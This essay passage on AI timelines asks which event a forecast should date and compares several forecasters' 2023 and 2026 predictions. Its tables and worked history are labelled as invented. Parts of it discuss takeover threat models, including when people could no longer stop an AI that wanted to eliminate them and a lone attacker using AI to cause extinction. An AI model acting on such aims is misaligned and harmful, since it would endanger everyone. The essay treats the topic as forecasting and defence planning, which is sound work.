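| The government builds defences against this kind of attack | 4 years | 1 January 2027 |
| The legislature bans the publication of such models | 18 months | 1 July 2028 |
| The company decides not to publish | None | 31 December 2029 |
| The police find and arrest the attacker | 60 days | 2 November 2030 |

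The failure to build defences, the release of the model and the attack can each be the point of no return for somebody. Which one matters most depends on how well each measure would have worked. For example, a government might be able to build defences and direct the police but do nothing about the model. If the defences would have a 90% chance of stopping the attack and the police only a 10% chance, the government loses almost 90% of its influence on 1 January 2027, three years before the model is published. If those odds were reversed, it would keep nearly all of its influence until November 2030.

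In this example, influence falls in steps, a pattern Hadshar calls "lumpy". This partly answers the LessWrong reviewer, who expected no identifiable moments, because publishing a model's weights is a clearly identifiable event that the company can't undo.

One company's release may matter less than it appears to. If a rival would have published an equally dangerous model six months later, the first company's restraint would delay the danger by six months. That delay would be valuable if the defences were nearly ready, but would help little if they were four years away and nobody had started building them. A ban on publication in only one country would have the same weakness.

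Real planners don't know the date of the attack, so they can't draw up a table like this one, but they might be able to estimate the average wait for a successful attack once the means are widely available. If attacks come at random and the average wait is ten years, a government that starts four years of defence work on the day of the release has a 67 per cent chance of finishing before the first success. If the average wait is one year, the chance is about 2 per cent. A ten-year wait makes the release a serious setback for the defenders, but a one-year wait makes it very nearly the point of no return, unless the police or somebody else can stop the attackers.

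People can also postpone these dates. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the ability to slow down or halt AI development as one of the factors that reduce the risk. A legislature that had already passed an emergency power to forbid a model's release might need a week to use it, instead of 18 months to write a law. Its last useful date would then move from July 2028 to late December 2029. This works only if officials recognise the danger in that final week, and a government might misuse the power.

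If the goal is to prevent extinction rather than mass death, some people can still affect the outcome after the attack begins. For a remote community with enough food, the last useful date to isolate itself is the day before the danger arrives, which could be weeks or months after 1 January 2031. If the attack worked by heating the whole planet, the last chance to act might come during the heating.

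## Which event an AI timeline should date

A government has to know roughly when the danger will begin to work out the latest date it can usefully start on a defence. Most AI timelines date a different event, such as AI becoming able to do office work, and people often quote the date without mentioning the event.

In November 2026, Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, wrote that he was very worried humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. An OpenAI employee who posts as roon found such statements confusing, because some people mean human extinction and others mean something milder, like gradual disempowerment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports the exchange in *Quickly, There's No Time* and lists six kinds of event that a timeline might refer to, ranging from the development of an AI with a particular ability to the death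 of everyone.

### Five common milestones

Some forecasters ask when AI will be able to do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs, meaning those done entirely on a computer. This milestone measures the range of work AI can do, not how many employers use it. An evaluator could test for it by giving an AI a random sample of these jobs for a few months, then asking the managers whether they would keep it. Governments can use the milestone to plan retraining and unemployment benefits, but they would also have to guess how long employers will take to switch. In the 2023 dialogue by Cotra and colleagues, Erdil thought that even if companies could run perfect digital copies of productive workers, the economy would probably take a few years to change, and maybe a decade.

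The dialogue's other question was when humanity or its descendants will use a thousand times as much energy as in 2023. This milestone measures physical growth and anyone could check it from energy statistics, but it would be a very late warning. At 2 per cent growth a year, a thousandfold rise takes about 350 years, and energy use would then equal roughly a ninth of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. If AI systems count as humanity's descendants, the milestone could come after every human had died. The date might help someone draft laws for industry in space, but it would not help anyone prevent an attack.

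A third milestone is AI that beats most professionals. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks involved, at no more than five times the cost of the equivalent human labour. The institute asks when most of its panel will agree that such a system exists, so nobody has to run thousands of comparisons to check. The date is useful to a student choosing a profession or a company planning its hiring. It is less useful for judging danger, because it leaves out models that companies don't sell and models that exceed the cost limit, which someone planning to kill everyone might be willing to pay for.

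The automation of AI research matters because it could speed up all later progress. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines several stages of this automation. An Automated Coder is AI so good that the company developing it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work. A Superhuman AI Researcher is so good at research that the company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI.

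No company will run either experiment, since it can keep both its staff and its AI, so forecasters look for indirect signs. Time horizons are a weak sign. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) point out in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They prefer to measure how much AI speeds up engineers and estimate how quickly the extra speed doubles. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast, the extra speed is 0.5, and three doublings would make them five times as fast.

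They also use revenue. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the leading companies' revenue is about $20 billion a year and would reach $100 trillion around the end of 2031 if it kept growing 4.1-fold annually. But it is unclear how much revenue would indicate AGI, and a company earns nothing directly from an AI it never sells. A better check is for outsiders to examine a company's records, as METR did at Anthropic. This milestone is useful for deciding whether companies should slow down and how carefully they must guard their models. Reaching it can also trigger a company's own rules. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Cotra concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy.

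Superintelligence is defined by how far AI exceeds the best humans. In chess, anyone can check this with a match, but in politics or military planning the judges would understand the subject less well than the AI. A country that wants to ban superintelligence needs a forecast of when it will arrive, because the ban has to be in place before then.

Toby Ord defends vague terms like AGI and superintelligence in *Broad Timelines*, a March 2026 essay published by Forethought. He imagines hikers climbing a mountain into cloud. From the valley, they can sensibly plan to rope themselves together inside the cloud, but once they're in the mist, they can't say at which step they entered it. He thinks AGI has become a less useful term for the same reason. A February 2026 article in Nature argued that the best AI should already count as AGI. Ord would set the bar higher, but he calls the matter debatable.

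### The dialogue of 2023

Cotra, Kokotajlo and Erdil spent three hours in 2023 trying to find out why their medians for the remote-jobs milestone (13, 4 and 40 years) differed so much. The moderator thought neither of the two events the dialogue asked about captured AI risk well, and guessed that most people would give later dates for both than for whatever they usually meant by their timelines.

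Kokotajlo and Cotra both started from estimates of how much computing power AGI would need. Cotra expected it to be harder to turn impressive models into useful workers than Kokotajlo did, and gave a 25 per cent chance that progress would be at least as fast as in his median forecast. Erdil thought there was an even chance that forecasting from computing power captured most of what mattered. If it didn't, he saw no clear path to AGI, so he gave a one-in-three chance that automating remote jobs would take more than 75 years.

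They also argued about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil would allow for it by multiplying his estimate, and Kokotajlo by adding about three years. Kokotajlo argued that the law applies to plans made by imagining a series of steps, but not to trends such as the growth of solar power, whose slope nobody halves to allow for projects running late.

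A misunderstanding about how one AI capability was defined made a difference of up to 65 percentage points to Erdil's forecast. Kokotajlo sketched a path to superintelligence by late 2026 and asked how confident the others would be, at each step, that AGI would arrive by 2027. At the step where many millions of people treat AI as a coworker, his own confidence was 90 per cent, Cotra's was 75 and Erdil's was 30. At the next step, where AI does nearly all of its developer's research, Erdil's rose to 95 per cent because he had pictured an AI that could do basically all the work of running an AI company. He explained that his estimate might hardly rise if the AI could do only the research.

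Erdil has changed his forecast by the most years. In his median scenario, AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within about five years, and it did so in under two. He also expected individual AI companies to earn around $30 billion a year after ten years, but a later commenter on the dialogue thought they would reach that in about three. Erdil cut his median for remote jobs from 40 years to 30, and by March 2026 Ord was citing 2045 as Erdil's estimate.

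About a year after the dialogue, Cotra wrote that her timelines had become much shorter because AI's progress on tasks lasting a few hours was almost twice as fast as she had expected. But she had also expected AI to be able to book her flights before it could do an hour of programming, and she still didn't have an AI that could do that booking. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was still 2027 then.

He and other forecasters then changed direction more than once. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks a number of named people, who mostly moved their forecasts earlier during 2023 and 2024 and later during 2025. Everybody who changed their forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier again. The meaning of a "short" timeline has changed too. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, recalls that before ChatGPT it meant a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20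 years. Some people with that view today would count as sceptics.

### Forecasts in 2026

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published by the AI Futures Project in the spring, moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The project's forecasts changed little in August but sharply in November, after METR published its report on Anthropic. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from that report that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of about 1.7. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of such a speedup by November.

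All of them now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development. Their simple extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, and a version of their full model that fits METR's finding gives a median of February 2027. They also forecast what they call Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all mental tasks.

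| Forecast made in 2026 | Milestone | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, March | AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | 10% by 2029, 50% by 2038, 90% by 2126 |
| Kokotajlo, as quoted by Ord in March | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all mental tasks | 10% by 2027, 50% by 2030, 90% some time after 2050 |
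| Experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute, April to May | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals, assuming this happens before 2100 | 25% by 2039, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2065 |
| Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | The same milestone as Kokotajlo's | 35% to 65% before 2028, depending on the forecaster |

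The institute's dates assume that AGI arrives this century, and the median expert gave that only an 80 per cent chance. Without that assumption, the chance of AGI is roughly 20 per cent by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. The superforecasters also gave 80 per cent, but their median date was slightly earlier, at 2047.

These experts and the AI Futures Project disagree by decades, and their definitions explain little of the gap. The institute's price limit and commercial release requirement should make its date later, but the project's AI has to match top experts rather than the 90th percentile, which is harder. The institute's survey predates METR's report on Anthropic. Its experts expected AI to be able to do software tasks of about 3.4 hours with 80 per cent success by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

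Other readers of METR's report are more cautious than the AI Futures Project. Zvi puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent. Naam finds that the length of task OpenAI's models complete 80 per cent of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

Ord responds to this disagreement by accepting a wide range of dates. He argues that nobody should be confident their own side is right when so many well-informed people disagree. He also notes that the individual forecasters are less certain than their medians suggest. The three curves from the 2023 dialogue have the same shape, stretched by different amounts, and they overlap considerably. Kokotajlo's figures from March give a 28 per cent chance that AI passes his milestone during the current American presidential term, 35 per cent during the next, 13 per cent during the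 one after and 24 per cent after that. A politician who planned only for the most likely term would therefore have a 65 per cent chance of being wrong.

### How fast AI changes the world

You can learn little about danger from a date for AGI unless you also know what follows and how quickly. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander estimates the time from AI that can do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs to each of several later events.

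| Event | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | 3 years | 10 years | Not given |
| AI is obviously smarter than top geniuses in 90% of fields | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years |
| AI could advance technology by a subjective century in one year | 2 years | 10 years | 50 years |
| People could no longer stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them | 3 years | 10 years | 50 years |

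"A subjective century in one year" means that if such an AI existed in 2030 and had its own laboratories and factories, then by 2031 the world could have technology that feels typical of 2130. The main objection is that many people usually have to work with one generation of technology before inventors can develop the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no amount of intelligence can fit a hundred of them into a year. Alexander replies that invention has already sped up enormously, since people discovered more in the past year than in the century from 4100 to 4000 BC. This comparison shows that the pace can rise a great deal over thousands of years, but not that it can do so within ten years.

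The median of a total is not generally the sum of the medians, so we can't add Alexander's median gap to his median date for AGI and conclude that the point of no return will come in 2044. Suppose the arrival of AGI and the gap after it are each equally likely to take 1, 10 or 100 years, and neither affects the other. Both medians are 10 years, but the median of the total is 101 years. With forecasts as lopsided as these, adding medians usually gives a date that is too early. In the scenario Alexander considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

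Cotra thinks most of the disagreement about AI risk is now about these gaps. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, she argues that many people who aren't very worried expect AGI soon but think it will transform the physical world very slowly. The people with the shortest timelines also tend to use milder definitions of AGI, which makes the gap between AGI and that transformation look longer.

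She proposes measuring progress in fields such as batteries, materials and robotics. If AI could do all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields in 2028, the measure would be how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields then made in each calendar year. Some people expect little change for months while AI improves itself, and then centuries of progress within months or even days. Others think AI must first automate factories and mines as well, so the same transformation would take years. Sceptics expect the pace to rise modestly or not at all. Alexander's AI would produce 100 years of progress in each calendar year.

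The answer affects nearly every other question about AI. Whoever was six months ahead in AI could probably dominate everyone else if that put them centuries ahead in weapons, but not if it put them only seven months ahead. There is little evidence on this. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute, asking 8 forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what would follow if AI research sped up, because people disagreed so much about how to interpret such a speed-up. In the institute's 2026 survey, experts gave on average a 35 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will matter about as much as electricity, and another 35 per cent that it will matter as much as agriculture or even the rise of humans.

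### A date defined by destructive power

None of these milestones marks when one person becomes able to kill everyone. A timeline could instead give the first day on which one motivated person, using the best AI available to them, could cause human extinction within a year.

This definition doesn't seem to have a well-known advocate, though similar ones exist. Alexander's point of no return, Ord's milestone and Kokotajlo's "overpower ability" all involve the power to defeat humanity, but the AI is the attacker in each. Yudkowsky's joke about the falling IQ needed to destroy the world is about individuals, but he didn't offer it as a forecast.

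The main reason to use such a date is that it would depend on how dangerous AI is rather than on its commercial success. Cotra notes that people expect a technology to become useful to them well before it becomes powerful enough to kill them. AI has broken that pattern, because programmers found it very useful while she still got almost nothing from it. Someone who judged the danger by their own use of AI, or by what companies were buying, could miss it completely. A definition based on destructive power would also ignore skills that an attacker doesn't need, so an AI could qualify even if it were very bad at interior design.

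The definition should specify a minimum chance of success, because "could" might mean one chance in two or one in a billion. It should also specify the person's budget and level of skill, and which AI models count. Counting the best models inside AI companies would give an earlier date than counting only those that anyone can download, but very few people could use the companies' internal models.

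Even then, nobody could safely test whether one person with advanced AI could cause human extinction. Only a successful attempt would prove it conclusively, and nobody would survive to record the result. A failed attempt would prove little, since the attacker might have been incompetent or unlucky. The same problem affects milestones that sound harmless. The campaigner Greg Colbourn suggested that a forecasting question could settle whether AGI exists by testing whether an AI could do AI research as well as top company staff. But he noted that the world might have to cross the point of no return to settle the question.

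The date can also move when AI hasn't changed. A new safeguard or a better defence can postpone it, and a defence that arrives after the date can remove the capability again. The date may never come if the obstacles that RAND identified hold. This is a drawback for an economist who wants to measure AI progress. It is partly an advantage for a government, because the date reflects the effect of its own work, but the government can't tell from a later date alone whether AI has slowed down or defences have improved.

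One way around the testing problem is to date the day when independent evaluators can no longer explain convincingly why one person with advanced AI couldn't cause human extinction. They could rely on safe tests of separate skills, such as the uplift trials and the simulated company network, without attempting the whole task. OpenAI reasoned similarly when it announced that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" hacking rating for Astra. This date would probably be too early, which is safer than being too late. It could still be too late if an attacker's AI found a method the evaluators hadn't thought of. The evaluators might also have to keep some of their reasons secret, which would make the date hard for others to check.

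### One history, read several ways

In this invented history, the destructive-power timeline uses a threshold of a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone within a year.

| Date | What happens | Timeline that ends |
|---|---|---|
| February 2029 | A company's unreleased AI becomes more valuable than all its human researchers | Automated AI research |
| September 2029 | The same company's AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs, but no customer can use it | Remote jobs |
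| January 2031 | The company sells the AI at 12 times the cost of human labour | None |
| May 2031 | With a newly published open-weight model, one person would have a 1% chance of killing everyone | Destructive power |
| January 2032 | AI far surpasses the best humans in nearly every field | Superintelligence |
| August 2032 | The price falls below five times the cost of human labour | AI that beats most professionals |
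| March 2033 | New defences cut the attacker's chance to almost nothing | Destructive power no longer met |
| 2095 | Energy use reaches a thousand times its 2023 level | Energy |

Five careful people could therefore agree about every event and still say that powerful AI arrived in 2029, 2031, 2032 or 2095. A company planning its hiring would rightly care most about August 2032, but by then the world has been in danger for 15 months. Automated AI research gives 27 months' warning of that danger if the company that achieves it tells somebody.

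If the new defences take three years to build, the dates in the table imply that the government began in March 2030. If it had begun when AI research became automated, it would have finished in February 2032 and cut the dangerous period from 22 months to nine. If it had waited for AI that beats most professionals, the period would have lasted more than four years.

If the government had started work on the defences in early 2028, they would have been ready before May 2031 and the destructive-power date would never have come. Every other date in the table could have stayed the same. Since nobody in this history attempts an attack, historians might never agree on whether the danger in 2031 was real.

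### The median or the 10 per cent date

Forecasters usually lead with the median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. Colbourn (2026), in *AI Risk timelines*, argues that they should instead lead with the date by which the chance reaches 10 per cent, and treat it as the deadline for a global treaty against superintelligence. He reasons that if astronomers saw a 10 per cent chance of aliens landing this year, nobody would wait for the median date. In January he claimed that the 10 per cent date for AGI was 2026.

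A critic replied that the forecasts behind this claim weren't about a dangerous AI. One Metaculus question was about when a single system would be able to pass a type of Turing test, answer some language puzzles, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. Colbourn thought any system that could do all four could do much else. The critic answered that a company could train one model on exactly those tasks, and that people worried about automated AI research should forecast it directly. The critic was right about the question, but forecasting a different milestone would make the median just as misleading if that milestone were badly chosen.

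Which date to plan for depends on how costly it is to be early or late. Suppose that each year of being ready too soon costs a government an amount E, and each year of being ready too late costs L. Its expected cost is lowest if it aims to be ready on the date by which the event has this chance of having happened:

chance = E / (E + L)

If being ready too early is as bad as being ready too late, the government should aim for the median date. If being late is nine times as bad, it should aim for the 10 per cent date, and if it is 99 times as bad, the 1 per cent date. Extinction would be immeasurably worse than a few years of unnecessary spending, so even the 10 per cent date may be too late for that danger. A company choosing when to retrain its accountants might reasonably use the median.

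Early dates also have drawbacks. A 1 per cent date depends on the least reliable part of a forecast, where forecasters have the fewest past cases to learn from. If the forecaster is well calibrated, a 10 per cent date will pass without incident nine times in ten, and the public may then decide that the forecaster was wrong.

Ord worries about this with any single date, and *AI 2027* shows why. In January 2026, after its authors moved their forecasts later, the Irish Examiner ran an article titled *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The article explained that 2027 had been their "most likely" year for fully autonomous coding, and that some of them expected it later, but the headline mentioned only destruction. By November the same group was again forecasting an intelligence explosion in 2027.

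Planning only for early dates would also neglect slow work. Ord estimates that a book takes about five years to have much effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of arriving within that time. The book would therefore lose about a fifth of its expected value, but it would still be worth writing if it would do several times as much good as any quicker project. He thinks governments should do more to prepare for AI that comes early, but that the people already working on AI risk may be focusing too much on that possibility.

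A forecast that gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles lets each reader choose the date that suits their decision. A forecast of destructive power would also need a fourth number, the probability that the event never happens.
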